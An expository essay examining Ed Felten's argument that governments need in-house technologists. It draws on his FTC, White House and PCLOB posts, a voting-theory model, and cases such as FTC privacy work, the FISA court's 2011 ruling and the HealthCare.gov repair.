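# Ed Felten's Case for Technologists Inside Government

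## What Felten argues and where he argued it

Ed Felten, a computer scientist and emeritus professor at Princeton University, argues that a government cannot oversee technology well unless it employs people who understand how the technology works, and that these people must be present when officials make decisions. An in-house technologist is someone with technical training whom a public body employs to advise on its work or carry it out, rather than a contractor, a lobbyist or an outside expert who testifies. Felten has made this case since 2012, at first about computer security and privacy and later about AI.

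### The posts behind the argument

Felten draws partly on his experience in three federal posts. From January 2011 until 2012 he was the first Chief Technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. The FTC announced the job as advisory. Its chairman, Jon Leibowitz, expected Felten to contribute to upcoming recommendations on online privacy and to enforcement actions, but the commissioners kept the power to bring cases.

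From May 2015 to January 2017, Felten was deputy US Chief Technology Officer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the President on policies and budgets involving science and technology. A month after leaving, Felten described the job in a talk that The Daily Princetonian, the student newspaper, covered in *U. prof Felten discusses role as deputy CTO at White House*. He distinguished his team from the White House staff who ran computer systems or social media. "We were policy advisors, so our job was to make words," he said. The job was also to give advice and be "instigators". One of the team's three missions was to bring more technology experts into government, so the view he argues for was also his office's policy.

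Dean Ball, who advised on AI at OSTP under the second Trump administration, told the interview series Statecraft that the office has no formal power and controls no budget. Any influence Felten had there depended on other officials wanting his advice. In an interview for Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), he described a tour-of-duty model in which most of his colleagues came from industry, universities or other agencies for a couple of years and then left.

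Felten's third post, which gave him a vote, was on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-member federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. He served from October 2018 until his removal in January 2025. The seat was part-time and he combined it with teaching, according to Schultz (2018), in *Felten confirmed as member of U.S. Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin had earlier spent a year as the board's first Technology Scholar, a job that involved explaining technology, not setting policy. In *Ed Felten to be Named as a PCLOB Board Member*, Bellovin (2018) welcomed the nomination as a sign that government had begun to value technical expertise. Felten made a more modest case for his usefulness in his 2019 written answers to the Senate, *Felten responses to questions for the record*. He said that the programmes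 under review were "often deeply technical in nature" and that he used his training to help the board understand them.

### The argument as he put it in 2024

Felten made his fullest recent statement of the case on 25 October 2024, on a panel at a Princeton conference about the next ten years of technology policy. The two accounts of it are a summary by the organisers, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (*Tech Policy*, 2024), and a university news story by Ali (*Tech policy conference highlighted the need for skilled talent across disciplines*, 2024). Neither is a transcript, and Felten founded the centre that wrote the summary.

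1. Officials who lack technical expertise tend to make policy with too broad a brush. Felten's example is the idea that all applications of facial recognition are bad.
2. When officials do not feel able to settle a policy themselves, it turns into a negotiation among companies.
3. Officials without expertise also miss problems that technology could help to solve.
4. They struggle to judge what companies say their products can do, and the companies disclose too little to make checking easy.
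5. Government should therefore build technical capacity of its own, by employing people who have the expertise and giving them a part in decisions.

The 2024 accounts describe Felten's conclusion only briefly, as a call to build technical capacity within government. The part of his conclusion about decisions comes from earlier statements, such as the February 2017 talk, where he said that "we need to have technical expertise in the room" when officials set the direction of policy.

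Felten's facial recognition example concerns rules that ignore how people use a technology. A ban on the technology itself would cover both a phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner and a camera network that follows people across a city. Felten said that such rules risk being the wrong policy and also undermine other policy goals, because even high-risk technologies can provide "a lot of solid value" when people apply them to the right problems. This is plausible, and the example shows that broad rules have drawbacks, but it does not show that ignorance produces them. A legislator may understand facial recognition well and still want a broad ban, because it is easier to enforce or because she does not trust the police to keep within a narrow one.

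Felten was blunter about the second premise. If policymakers feel unable to determine the policy, he said, the heads of companies and powerful interest groups "will do it for them". Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy notes that large firms have policy teams that package their positions and know whom to approach, while most small firms have nobody to send. Negotiations among companies therefore mostly involve large ones.

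Felten said the shortage of expertise was only one reason for the lack of a federal privacy law. Alondra Nelson, a former head of OSTP on the same panel, blamed gridlock, which she said had stopped good technology bills that members of Congress had repeatedly introduced. If she is right, more technologists in Congress or the agencies would not have done much to help pass a privacy law.

The fourth premise is the least dramatic and probably the strongest. A company knows more about its own product than any official does and has reason to describe it favourably, so an official who cannot test the description has to take it on trust. Two Princeton students who had worked at the FTC told the same conference that technical staff are important for understanding industry claims.

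All four premises describe what goes wrong when expertise is absent, but the conclusion also requires that outside expertise, bought from a contractor or borrowed from a university, is not enough. Felten came closest to explaining why in the 2017 interview, where he blamed failed government computer projects partly on over-reliance on contractors and on splitting the work among them, which left nobody properly in charge. That explanation concerns building systems and applies only partly to regulating companies.

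Felten wanted officials to look for useful technology to encourage, and to write rules that work for companies of all sizes. He was not arguing for more regulation, and he warned the conference against "thinking like a regulator", by which he meant considering only what government should stop or control.

He had a commercial interest when he said this. The event's programme, Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *CITP Conference*, listed him as co-founder and chief scientist of Offchain Labs, a blockchain company, and the company's own page, Offchain Labs' *Ed Felten*, does the same. He was also still a member of the PCLOB, which the programme did not list. A young firm in a contested industry stands to gain from regulators who understand its product and avoid broad rules. Felten was already making the argument six years before he co-founded the company in 2018, so the interest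 cannot explain where it came from, and neither account of his remarks mentions blockchain. But the interest is a reason to treat his 2024 emphasis on overbroad rules and smaller companies with some care.

### The 2016 report

The same view appears in an official report that Felten helped produce, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), hereafter the 2016 report. The council coordinates science policy across agencies for the White House. Felten called himself the "quarterback" of the administration's AI initiative, which held public workshops, briefed officials and set up an interagency group. He said the initiative produced its reports because of industry's intense interest in AI, rapid advances in the laboratory, and public warnings from people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk about machines of superhuman intelligence.

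The 2016 report is a collective work. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that developed it, which included representatives of 20 departments and agencies and seven White House offices. A parent committee reviewed the text and concurred, and the acknowledgments credit staff across government without naming an author. The chapter on regulation cites a post by Felten and Terah Lyons, the subcommittee's executive secretary, for its account of public comments. It is not known who drafted the sentences on expertise, but they state the Obama administration's position, which Felten shared.

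The central sentence says that agencies need "in-house technical expertise" to guide their decisions if they are to regulate AI and similar technologies well. The next one extends the need to senior level and to every stage of the regulatory process. Two recommendations follow:

- Recommendation 5 asks agencies to draw on senior technical expertise when they set regulatory policy for products that contain AI. It calls for collaboration among agency leaders, staff who know the existing rules, and technical experts who know AI. Leaders should recruit the experts or find them among existing staff, and should make sure there are enough technical "seats at the table".
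- Recommendation 6 asks agencies to use the full range of personnel assignment and exchange schemes, so that the federal workforce has more varied perspectives on the current state of technology.

The report's example of such a scheme is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program, which allows temporary assignments between the federal government and state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and other eligible organisations. A professor can spend a period at an agency, and an agency employee can teach at a university and interest students in federal work. Private companies do not appear on the list, although Felten pointed to companies such as Google and IBM as a driving force in AI at the time.

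Recommendation 5 goes further than a call for hiring, because an agency could employ many engineers and still leave them out of policy meetings. But it is only advice, with no set number of posts, no funding and no guidance for when the technical expert and the agency's leaders disagree.

Most people who answered the White House's request for comments opposed broad regulation of AI and wanted agencies to adapt their existing rules. The report's case study therefore covers automated cars and drones, which fall under two existing regulators inside the Department of Transportation, one for road vehicles and one for aircraft. It also shows why such a regulator might need technical staff. There is about one death per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads, so to match human drivers an automated car must handle a great many rare situations, such as crossing a double yellow line to avoid a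 crash. A system that learns from data is more dependable in situations that resemble its training examples. Somebody at the agency therefore has to judge whether a manufacturer's data include enough of the rare cases, and in 2016 the car industry had no common system for reporting near misses.

The report also gives an example of the missed opportunities mentioned in Felten's third premise. The Department of Labor had a research budget of $14 million, compared with more than $30 billion at the National Institutes of Health, and this limited the department's ability to explore AI tutoring for workers without a college education.

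The report was mostly dismissive of concerns about superintelligence. The council's technology committee judged that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. The committee expected general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, to be at least decades away.

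Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how, by 2026, the White House was intervening in the release of a single general-purpose model, Anthropic's Mythos, with no set thresholds and no specific legal authority to block it. Lawfare discussed reported plans for the government to vet the most advanced models before release, and whether licensing similar to drug approval would eventually follow.

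### How the emphasis moved

Felten has argued for much the same conclusion since 2012, but to different audiences. In 2012 he was telling technologists how to gain influence with officials. He was still addressing technologists in August 2015, three months into his White House job, when he and Ashkan Soltani, then the FTC's Chief Technologist, gave security researchers a talk titled *How Security Research Can Impact Policy* (Felten and Soltani, 2015). They observed that nearly every major policy debate has a technical side, yet few technologists take part outside science agencies such as the National Science Foundation. Besides technical knowledge, they said, a newcomer needs only a basic grasp of law and policy and the ability to communicate with policymakers.

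The 2016 report told regulators to recruit technologists. In April 2017, back at Princeton, Felten again addressed his own profession, this time more reproachfully. He said computer scientists "need to develop a culture of government service" and that it was not good for the field or for society "to sit back". He pointed to the engineers who had taken short government posts to repair HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website. In a later interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, he said he wanted government to hold algorithms accountable in a "technically sophisticated" way. He expected large technology companies to join the policy debate, and perhaps a mild increase in regulation.

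In 2017 Felten warned that if scientists and engineers stayed away, decisions would still get made, but without the input they needed. In 2024 he named the people who would make those decisions. He also treated companies as a larger part of the problem and added that their claims are difficult to check. Some of this change reflects the audience. Someone speaking to security researchers will naturally urge them to take part, and someone writing a report for agencies will tell them what to do, so a new emphasis isn't necessarily a change of mind.

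Felten appears to have last made the argument in public at the October 2024 conference, and no statement of his on in-house technologists from 2025 or 2026 has surfaced. His known appearances in 2025 were on other subjects. He joined a panel of cryptographers at the RSAC security conference to discuss AI, quantum computing and cryptocurrencies. In April 2025 he spoke at length about his company to Weilin (2025), in *Interview with Offchain Labs co-founder Ed Felten*, where government came up mainly as a place where he had learned how communities reach consensus.

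## The theoretical case: how decisions are made and how experts can help

Felten gave his reasons in three keynote talks to technical audiences. In June 2012, while still at the FTC, he spoke in Boston at a technology law workshop held by USENIX, an association of computer systems researchers and engineers. That talk was mostly practical advice on dealing with officials. His August 2013 talk at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington added a theory of voting to explain why officials behave as they do. He presented the theory again in December 2018 to machine learning researchers at the NeurIPS conference in Montreal.

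### Voting as a way to settle disagreements

In *Machine Learning Meets Public Policy*, the slides for the 2018 talk, Felten described democracy as "an algorithm for resolving disagreements". Unlike science, it does not settle questions by finding out what is true, and he considered this "a feature, not a bug". A vote settles any question, however hard, in a fixed amount of time. It does not require voters to agree on the facts, which they might never do, or to give a coherent explanation of the result.

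The price is that the results may not fit together, which Felten showed with a small model. Each voter gives every bill a value, positive if she likes it and negative if she does not, and votes for anything she values above zero. The bills are independent, so two bills together are worth the sum of their separate values. A bill passes if a majority votes for it. In this model every individual is consistent, because someone who favours each of two bills will also favour the pair. The group need not be:

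| Voter | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Bob | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Charlie | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | fails 1–2 |

Bill 1 passes with votes from Alice and Charlie, and bill 2 passes with votes from Bob and Charlie. But Alice and Bob each dislike one bill twice as much as they like the other, so both vote against a package that combines the two. A majority vote on a single bill doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, but strength of feeling decides how Alice and Bob vote on the package.

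Felten then divided the voters into districts, each with a representative who supports a bill exactly when most of her constituents do. If Alice, Bob and Charlie make up a district, their representative votes for bill 1, for bill 2, and against a bill containing both. She looks incoherent, although she has followed her constituents every time. She also looks indifferent to facts, because an expert who proves that bill 2 will not work gives her no reason to change her vote unless the proof also changes her constituents' minds.

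The inconsistency in Felten's table is real and well known. It is a version of Anscombe's paradox, which Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, illustrate with five voters and three equally important measures. Three voters each want only one measure, a different one in each case, and the other two want all three. Every measure has three votes out of five, yet the package of all three loses because three voters dislike most of it. The effect can therefore arise even when voters care equally about every measure. It does require contested issues, however. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, prove that it cannot happen when the average majority, weighted by how much voters care about each issue, is at least three quarters.

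The point about facts is weaker. Felten's representative ignores facts only because he defined her as someone who copies her constituents. Real legislators sometimes vote against opinion in their districts, and voters' preferences depend partly on what they think a bill will do.

Felten's slides list three complications: inconsistent voters, legislators who make deals, and administrative agencies that answer to voters only indirectly. The agencies matter most for his wider argument because he had worked in one and the 2016 report made its recommendations to them. When the FTC takes a company to court, it has to prove what the company did, so facts and the people who can establish them matter more there than in the model.

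### The amendment problem

Suppose a bill lacks a majority and its sponsor has a list of possible amendments that do not overlap. The sponsor must work out whether some set of them would make the bill pass. Felten called this the amendment problem and told both audiences that it is NP-complete.

You can check a proposed answer easily by adding up what each voter thinks of the bill and the chosen amendments, then counting the votes. Finding an answer is harder, because every extra amendment doubles the number of possible packages. Twenty amendments allow about a million packages, and fifty allow about a quadrillion. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions can be checked quickly and a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for solving every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than some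 fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem.

Felten's slides state the result without proof, but a case with three voters shows why the problem is hard. One voter opposes the bill and every amendment, so the sponsor needs both of the others. Ann values the bill at −999 and each amendment at some positive whole number. Ben values the bill at 1,001 and dislikes each amendment exactly as much as Ann likes it. Ann will vote yes only if her values for the chosen amendments total at least 1,000, and Ben only if that same total is at most 1,000. The sponsor must therefore choose amendments whose values to Ann add up to exactly 1,000. When the list of amendments and the target total can be any size, this is the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

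NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a real sponsor may have only a handful of amendments and a few voting blocs to consider, though she has to guess at the numbers. The result supports Felten's more modest point that the system will look irrational from close up, without making legislating hopeless. For example, an odd addition to a bill may have won the last vote it needed.

In the model, an expert can also change an outcome without changing anybody's values. If bill 1 in the table were redesigned to cut Bob's loss from 2 to 0.5, he would gain half a point overall from the package, which would then pass two to one. A technologist may be the only person who knows that the redesign is possible.

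### What officials need to know

Technologists liked to mock Senator Ted Stevens for describing the Internet as a series of tubes. According to the conference report by Book, Bugiel and colleagues (2013), *SEC ’13*, Felten defended him in the 2013 keynote because engineers talk about networks as pipes all the time. In the abstract of that talk, *Dr. Felten Goes To Washington*, he promised to explain why it can be "perfectly fine" for policymakers not to understand how the Internet works. His reason was that they have to cover too many subjects to be expert in all of them, so they need to be able to use experts to make good decisions.

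In Boston he had ranked officials by this ability on what he called a "cluelessness scale", which IT World Canada's *Expert* reported level by level:

- **Level 0:** officials who are not experts but know how to find experts and work with them. Felten considered this the desired state for a general decision-maker.
- **Level 1:** officials who can recognise experts but cannot work with them.
- **Level 2:** officials who cannot tell real experts from pseudo-experts.
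- **Level 3:** officials who do not recognise that a field has any expertise in it.

A senator who knows nothing about encryption can therefore be at level 0, and one who has picked up a lot of jargon can be at level 2. In 2013 Felten turned the scale into a "ladder of cluefulness" and added a top rung for experts who work effectively with decision-makers.

Level 2 is a problem for his conclusion, because an official who cannot tell real experts from false ones may well hire a false one. When someone in the 2013 audience asked how to help politicians identify quacks, Felten suggested teaching them which credentials count. His examples were long membership of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the Internet, and a place on a conference's programme committee. He admitted that people with credibility sometimes have an employer with a stake in the decision.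 A good technologist in government can help judge later candidates, but someone has to make the first appointment without that help.

### Three ways to advise

Experts often give officials the technical facts and leave the decision to them. Felten thought this arrangement worked badly, though he said in 2012 that everyone feels good about it because the expert stays out of politics and the official gets to decide. An expert can never pass on enough information to make the official an expert too, and above all "you can't transfer your intuition". The official usually gets a "brain dump" of more than anyone could absorb.

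Other experts tell the official what to decide. In 2012 Felten objected on practical grounds that this can be overbearing and that officials stop listening. By 2018 he had also objected on principle, with a slide that read "Who elected you?" An engineer may know better than a senator what a technology will do, but that doesn't give the engineer the authority to decide whose interests should come first.

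Felten's preferred method starts with questions. When a friend from out of town wants a restaurant, a sensible person asks how much she wants to spend, whether she has a car, and whether she cares about food or "just want[s] some fuel", rather than reciting every menu in the city or simply naming a place. The answers rule out most of the list. An adviser can do the same for an official, mainly by helping to eliminate the really bad options. *NeurIPS 2018*, an economist's notes on the conference (Püttmann, 2018), summarised the advice as finding out what decision-makers prefer and then giving them a menu of recommendations based on those preferences.

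In the 2018 version, Felten credited officials with knowledge as well as preferences. A legislator may know which compromise has already failed, or what her constituents will put up with. So Felten described the exchange as a back-and-forth over many rounds, according to a write-up by the trade publisher Packt Hub.

This is better than the alternatives, but it gives the adviser a good deal of power. The friend will find out at dinner whether the restaurant was good, but an official may never learn that her adviser left out a workable option. She cannot easily check, since she asked him because she lacks the expertise. The method respects her authority only if the adviser rules out options by her standards. If he uses his own, he is still dictating the decision, but less openly.

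### Whether the adviser has to be an employee

The voting model and the cluelessness scale do not establish that experts must work for the government. Under the voting model, facts alone do not decide votes, and the scale describes officials who can use experts from inside or outside government. Felten based his case for in-house staff on what good advice requires. In his 2018 slides, he called for "engagement over time", "mutual trust" and "boots on the ground", because "we need to be in the room". The Royal Society (2018), Britain's national academy of sciences, took this to mean posts as advisers or civil servants, though its account of the talk also mentioned less formal ways to take part. Packt Hub reported that Felten wanted some technologists to do this work on behalf of the rest.

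Some of Felten's answers in 2013 make the step look less necessary. When a Google employee asked what people who cannot take a sabbatical should do, he told her to build a relationship with a policymaker or the policymaker's staff, and said that educating a staff member well might achieve more than talking to the decision-maker. He had also learned much of what he knew about government from outside it, through his fight over the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and his work as an adviser on the Microsoft antitrust case.

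Felten also used the DMCA, a 1998 law that restricts people from bypassing copy protection, as his example of outside advice failing. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *DMCA As Censorship* (2013), he recalled that researchers had foreseen the threat to their work and asked Congress for an exemption. Fifty security researchers signed one letter, the heads of major scientific societies sent another, and the leading professional society for computer scientists sent a third. "Our voice wasn't heard," he wrote. The letters show that good credentials and a clear warning may not be enough. But Felten attributed the failure to major interests that had a great deal at stake in the law, and a computer scientist on a committee's staff would have faced the same interests.

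A better argument for employing technologists is that few independent outsiders have time to talk with officials repeatedly. A professor can write a letter or testify, but then has classes to teach. The outsiders who do have time tend to be paid by companies, and theirs are the claims an official most needs to check. An employee can also see confidential evidence and hear about a decision while it is still open. At the FTC, Felten advised the chairman and acted as an internal consultant to the rest of the agency, and he made an effort to build good relations with its staff early. A long-term arrangement with a university could provide some of these benefits, but a staff post is the most straightforward way to get regular advice that is independent of the companies concerned.

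Felten told the Boston audience that more technologists in government would bring "soft power" even without positions of authority. He did not expect quick results, and pointed to economists, who had become prominent in government but "didn't do that overnight".

### The objection from too much deference

Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the free-market Mercatus Center, thinks governments already defer too much to people like Felten. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), he argued that AI affects medicine, work, copyright and many other areas where technologists have no special authority, so policy they lead will have blind spots. He counted only four people with non-technical backgrounds among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee.

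Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that Congress set up in 2020 to study a shared national resource of computing power and data for AI researchers. The law required its 12 members to be technical experts. Their 104-page final report had detailed plans for running the resource, but only two paragraphs on the problem the resource was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt considered that problem an economic question of whether the cost of computing keeps newcomers out of AI. He cited market research suggesting that in most cases it does not, and concluded that the engineers had designed a product without asking whether anyone needed it.

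Congress had asked the task force whether such a resource was advisable as well as how to set it up, so two paragraphs on the need for one look thin. The example suggests that the members' training was the reason, but one report is not enough to show that. A panel of economists might also have spent most of its pages on the plan Congress requested. Mittelsteadt did not say that the task force had failed or that the resource was a bad idea, and he agreed that government needs more technologists and in most cases has too little technical capacity. He objected to putting technologists in charge and leaving other experts out.

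Felten had dealt with part of this five years earlier. The question "Who elected you?" is a reason for technologists to advise rather than rule. Axios' *AI makers get political* reported that he told AI researchers in Montreal to stop assuming they knew what was best for people. An in-house technologist who followed his advice would leave the choice of goals to officials, which answers the worry that experts will impose their values.

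Deferring completely to an elected official's values does not resolve the worry about blind spots. A technologist who does so can still be wrong about a question of fact, such as whether computing costs keep firms out of a market, and the mistake would shape the options the official sees. Felten's scale provides a partial reply, because an official at level 0 knows how to find experts of every kind and would also call in an economist. But the technologist is then one adviser among several, and the official must notice which of the others she needs.

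## Evidence from cases Felten saw or studied

Three cases bear on Felten's argument: his own time at the FTC; a secret court's ruling on surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), which he analysed after its release; and the repair of HealthCare.gov, which he learned about from people who took part. The sample is small, and Felten, who advocates putting more technologists in government, is the main source for all three. None includes a comparable agency that faced the same problem without technologists. The cases can show how technical knowledge reached a decision or failed to reach it, but not how often it improves decisions.

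### The FTC in 2011–12

Felten advised the FTC's chairman and staff and served as the agency's link to the technical community. He had no operational duties. "I'm not the person whose phone buzzes when the network goes down," he told his Boston audience in 2012, according to Computerwoche's *FTC chief technologist Felten urges techies to enter, influence government*.

Felten gave a fuller list of his work in *Declaration of Professor Edward W. Felten*, a sworn statement he made in 2013 for a lawsuit over phone surveillance. He said he took part in many investigations, helped create the FTC's major privacy report of March 2012, and advised on rulemaking and on negotiating consent orders, which are settlements that bind a company to certain conduct and expose it to fines if it breaks them. He did not say which cases or passages his advice had changed, and outsiders can't easily find out because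 FTC investigations are confidential.

One piece of his work did become public. Companies often replace an email address or phone number with a hash, a scrambled-looking number that is always the same for the same input, and then call the data anonymous. In April 2012, Felten warned on the FTC's technology blog that assuming hashed data is anonymous is "risky at best, and usually wrong". A hash is hard to reverse, but a computer can hash every possible Social Security number and look for the match. There are at most a billion of them, and Felten estimated that the search would take less time than getting a cup of coffee.

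FTC staff were still citing the post in July 2024. They listed later cases in which the agency accused companies of this mistake, including one against Nomi, which tracked shoppers through their phones, and one against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. The citation shows that staff were still using a technologist's explanation more than a decade after his 18 months at the agency, though it does not prove that they would have missed the problem without Felten.

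The March 2012 privacy report is harder to assess. It recommended practices for businesses and called for a law regulating data brokers. Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, examined two of the FTC's privacy reports that year and found that both had too little data and analysis, according to the institute's summary, *The FTC and Privacy* (2012). A chief technologist can explain how online tracking works, but measuring how common it is takes staff and equipment, and the FTC had little of either.

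Peter Maass described the FTC's shortage of technologists in a ProPublica investigation of June 2012, also available as eCampus News' *How a lone grad student scooped the government* (2012). The division that did most of the agency's privacy work had 50 staff but only one privacy technologist, who worked part-time while pursuing a doctorate in Philadelphia. The Division of Financial Practices and the six-person mobile phone unit each had one technologist. The whole agency employed 1,176 people, down from more than 1,700 in the 1970s.

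The privacy technologists also had poor equipment. Security filters on their office computers blocked websites they needed to examine. When Christopher Soghoian, the first of the technologists, tried to download a program for inspecting Wi-Fi traffic, his boss told him within minutes that he had set off an alarm. The agency kept a handful of unfiltered machines in locked labs, but the technologists found it easier to connect their own laptops to the internet through their own phones. They twice got an unfiltered computer delivered to their office, but nobody connected either one. Felten had an unfiltered desktop and thought it was the only one in the building. He told Maass that the agency was passing up chances to measure what was happening on people's computers and phones.

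For the mobile unit's report on children's apps, staff checked whether the pages selling 400 apps disclosed what data the apps would collect, according to eCampus News. They did not test what data the apps actually took, though the FTC promised deeper research later. This fits Felten's premise that officials without technical capacity struggle to check what companies say about their products.

The FTC may have needed more lawyers and stronger legal powers more than it needed technologists. Soghoian himself said that "the bottlenecks are the lawyers for the most part", and eCampus News reported that about 20 lawyers worked on privacy cases. The agency had limited power to fine a company for a first offence. It also concentrated on deception, which was hard to allege against a company that said very little about how it used data. More technologists would have found more problems, but the FTC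 would still have had only about 20 lawyers to pursue them under a weak law.

The FTC objected to the article. Its director of public affairs, Prewett (2012), pointed to 40 cases on data security and 16 on children's privacy, among many others. She disputed several details, but not the article's claims about the filtered computers or the number of technologists. Her main complaint was about the headline, which said that a graduate student had "scooped" the government.

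The student was Jonathan Mayer of Stanford, who revealed in February 2012 that Google was tracking people who used Apple's Safari browser. Safari blocked cookies from advertising networks by default, and Google had told users that this setting would stop it from tracking them. But an exception in the browser let Google place one temporary cookie, after which Safari accepted the rest. In August Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for violating one of its orders. David Vladeck, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said that his staff had been investigating well before Mayer's findings appeared. MediaPost's *FTC* reported his remark but also listed five other privacy problems that academics and independent developers had exposed since 2009.

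If Vladeck was right, we learn little from the Safari case about the FTC's ability to detect violations and more about how outsiders and officials depend on each other. Mayer could show what Google's code did, but only the government could make Google pay, and it could do so because the company was already under a consent order from 2011. By the time of that order, the FTC had both hired its first technologists and gained more aggressive leaders, so it is hard to credit the order to either change alone.

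### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court supervises the government's intelligence surveillance. It works in secret, and in 2011 it had no opposing party to contest what the government told it. In August 2013 the government released a 2011 opinion in which the court had found some of the NSA's activities illegal. Felten analysed the opinion the next day in a Princeton CITP blog post, *NSA, the FISA Court, and Risks of Tech Summaries*.

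About 91% of the internet traffic that the NSA captured came from service providers, for example when an email company turned over the contents of a targeted account. The other 9% came from backbone links, the main lines of the internet. Equipment there compared passing data with approved patterns, such as a targeted email address, and recorded anything that matched. It was supposed to record one communication at a time, but it could record only a whole "transaction", such as the exchange between a person's computer and a mail server while that person read email. About 10% of these transactions contained several communications, some of which might have nothing to do with a target.

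A summary that covered only the usual case would therefore have been accurate nine times out of ten but would have left out the over-collection that the court found illegal. A judge could not have spotted the gap by reading carefully, because an account with a fact missing can be as clear and consistent as a complete one. Giving her everything would not have helped either, because somebody has to pick out the facts that bear on the legal question, which Felten said requires some knowledge of both the law and the technology. In this court, the NSA chose the facts. Felten accepted that its employees might try in good faith to tell the judges what they needed to know and still, through error and institutional pressure, omit facts that were "unhelpful".

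The court complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. An earlier one concerned phone records, whose bulk collection the court had approved since May 2006 on a mistaken understanding of how the NSA used them. The court established this only in March 2009. The count includes only misrepresentations that the government disclosed, so it doesn't show how many the court never heard about.

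The court had its own staff to question the government. FISC's *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* (2013) explains that a court attorney would often telephone officials about an application and then write an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. An engineer in that job might have asked better questions. For example, she might have challenged the NSA's statement that it had no reasonable way to capture single messages, which the court took at face value. But she would still have depended on the NSA for the answers.

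Felten instead wanted Congress to create an opposing party in the surveillance court. In an ordinary court, the other side can see the underlying facts and cross-examine the expert who summarised them. He said the new party would need technical evidence and expertise to be effective, but it would not have to employ its experts permanently or be part of the court. The NSA had plenty of in-house technologists, and they did not help the judges. The case is strong evidence that an overseer needs technical knowledge independent of the body it oversees, but weaker evidence that this knowledge must come from in-house staff.

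Felten was doing similar work himself in open court that month. He wrote his sworn statement for the American Civil Liberties Union, which was suing to stop the NSA's collection of phone records. He estimated that a day's three billion calls, at 50 bytes a record, would produce about 140 gigabytes of data. He also explained that a computer can analyse such records more easily than the calls themselves because phone numbers and times follow a standard format, while conversations do not. He did this as a professor working from public information, whereas an expert in the secret court would also have needed access to what the NSA knew.

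Congress partly addressed this in 2015. The USA FREEDOM Act requires the court to appoint an amicus curiae, an outside adviser, when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, unless the court finds the appointment inappropriate. The text reproduced by Lawfare also says that the court "may" appoint someone to provide technical expertise. Appointing a technical expert was still optional in the U.S. Code at the end of 2025.

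The judges were slow to use the option. In July 2017 six senators urged the presiding judge, Rosemary Collyer, to add a technical amicus or a full-time technical employee, according to the national security blog emptywheel's *If a Tech Amicus Falls in the Woods* (2017). By September Collyer had replied that suitable experts were hard to find. *USA Freedom Act Scofflaw Rosemary Collyer* (2017), on the same blog, disputed this, naming Steven Bellovin as one of several who already had security clearance. It also doubted that an expert would achieve much, on the grounds that Collyer was unwilling to challenge the government's assertions. A judge like that would not be at level 0 on Felten's scale, however good her advisers were.

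The court put two technologists on its list of potential advisers in October 2018 and two more in October 2021, according to FISC's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae*. The judges may call on these advisers, but the list does not show whether they have.

### HealthCare.gov and the US Digital Service

HealthCare.gov failed badly at its launch, before Felten joined the White House, but he later worked with some of the people who had helped repair it. In his 2017 interview with Princeton University, he said the government brought in a fairly small team of excellent engineers and gave more power to technical staff already in government who had been trying to fix such problems. Together they repaired the system in a few months.

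According to Felten, officials then concluded that they needed enough engineers to work on several emergencies at once, and that they needed to send them in before a project was in serious trouble. The result was the US Digital Service, which grew to more than 200 people and sent small teams to agencies across the government. Felten thought of these teams as "tech special forces". One went to the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the backlog of claims had reached what he called a scandalous level. He said the backlog "did come down and down and down".

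The most useful detail in this account is that the government already had technical staff when the website failed, but they lacked the authority to fix the problems. This supports the half of Felten's argument about including technologists in decisions, and it counts against any reform that only hires more of them.

His account is less reliable as a measure of what the engineers achieved. He was describing the work of colleagues in an administration he had just left, and its technology office had a mission to recruit more people like them. At HealthCare.gov, the new team arrived at about the same time as the change in authority, so either could have made the larger difference. He gave no figures for the veterans' backlog, and said reducing it took "a lot of breaking of bureaucratic logjams" as well as automation. Felten did not try to separate the Digital Service's contribution from what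 the department was doing anyway, as an evaluation would have to.

Recruiting engineers from industry raised another concern. Late in the Obama administration, Government Executive reported that some officials quietly wondered whether Google already had too much influence in government. Engineers on short tours of duty bring recent industry experience, but many will expect to go back, which weakens the claim that government employees are more independent than outside advisers.

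We also can't learn much about regulation from HealthCare.gov. Anyone can see whether people are able to use a repaired website, but there is no such simple test for a technologist's advice to a regulator, because the benefit may be that the regulator avoids writing a bad rule.

### Whether outside advice is enough

By April 2019, the FTC's chief technologist post had been empty for about a year. Neil Chilson, who had been acting chief technologist, questioned how much the post mattered for enforcement. In an interview for Marketplace's *The FTC has no chief technologist as it weighs big tech investigations*, he said the job usually went to an academic who stayed for about a year, while cases often lasted many years. He didn't think a chief technologist had ever been the main technical expert on a case. When staff needed an expert, he said, they hired one who knew the particular issue.

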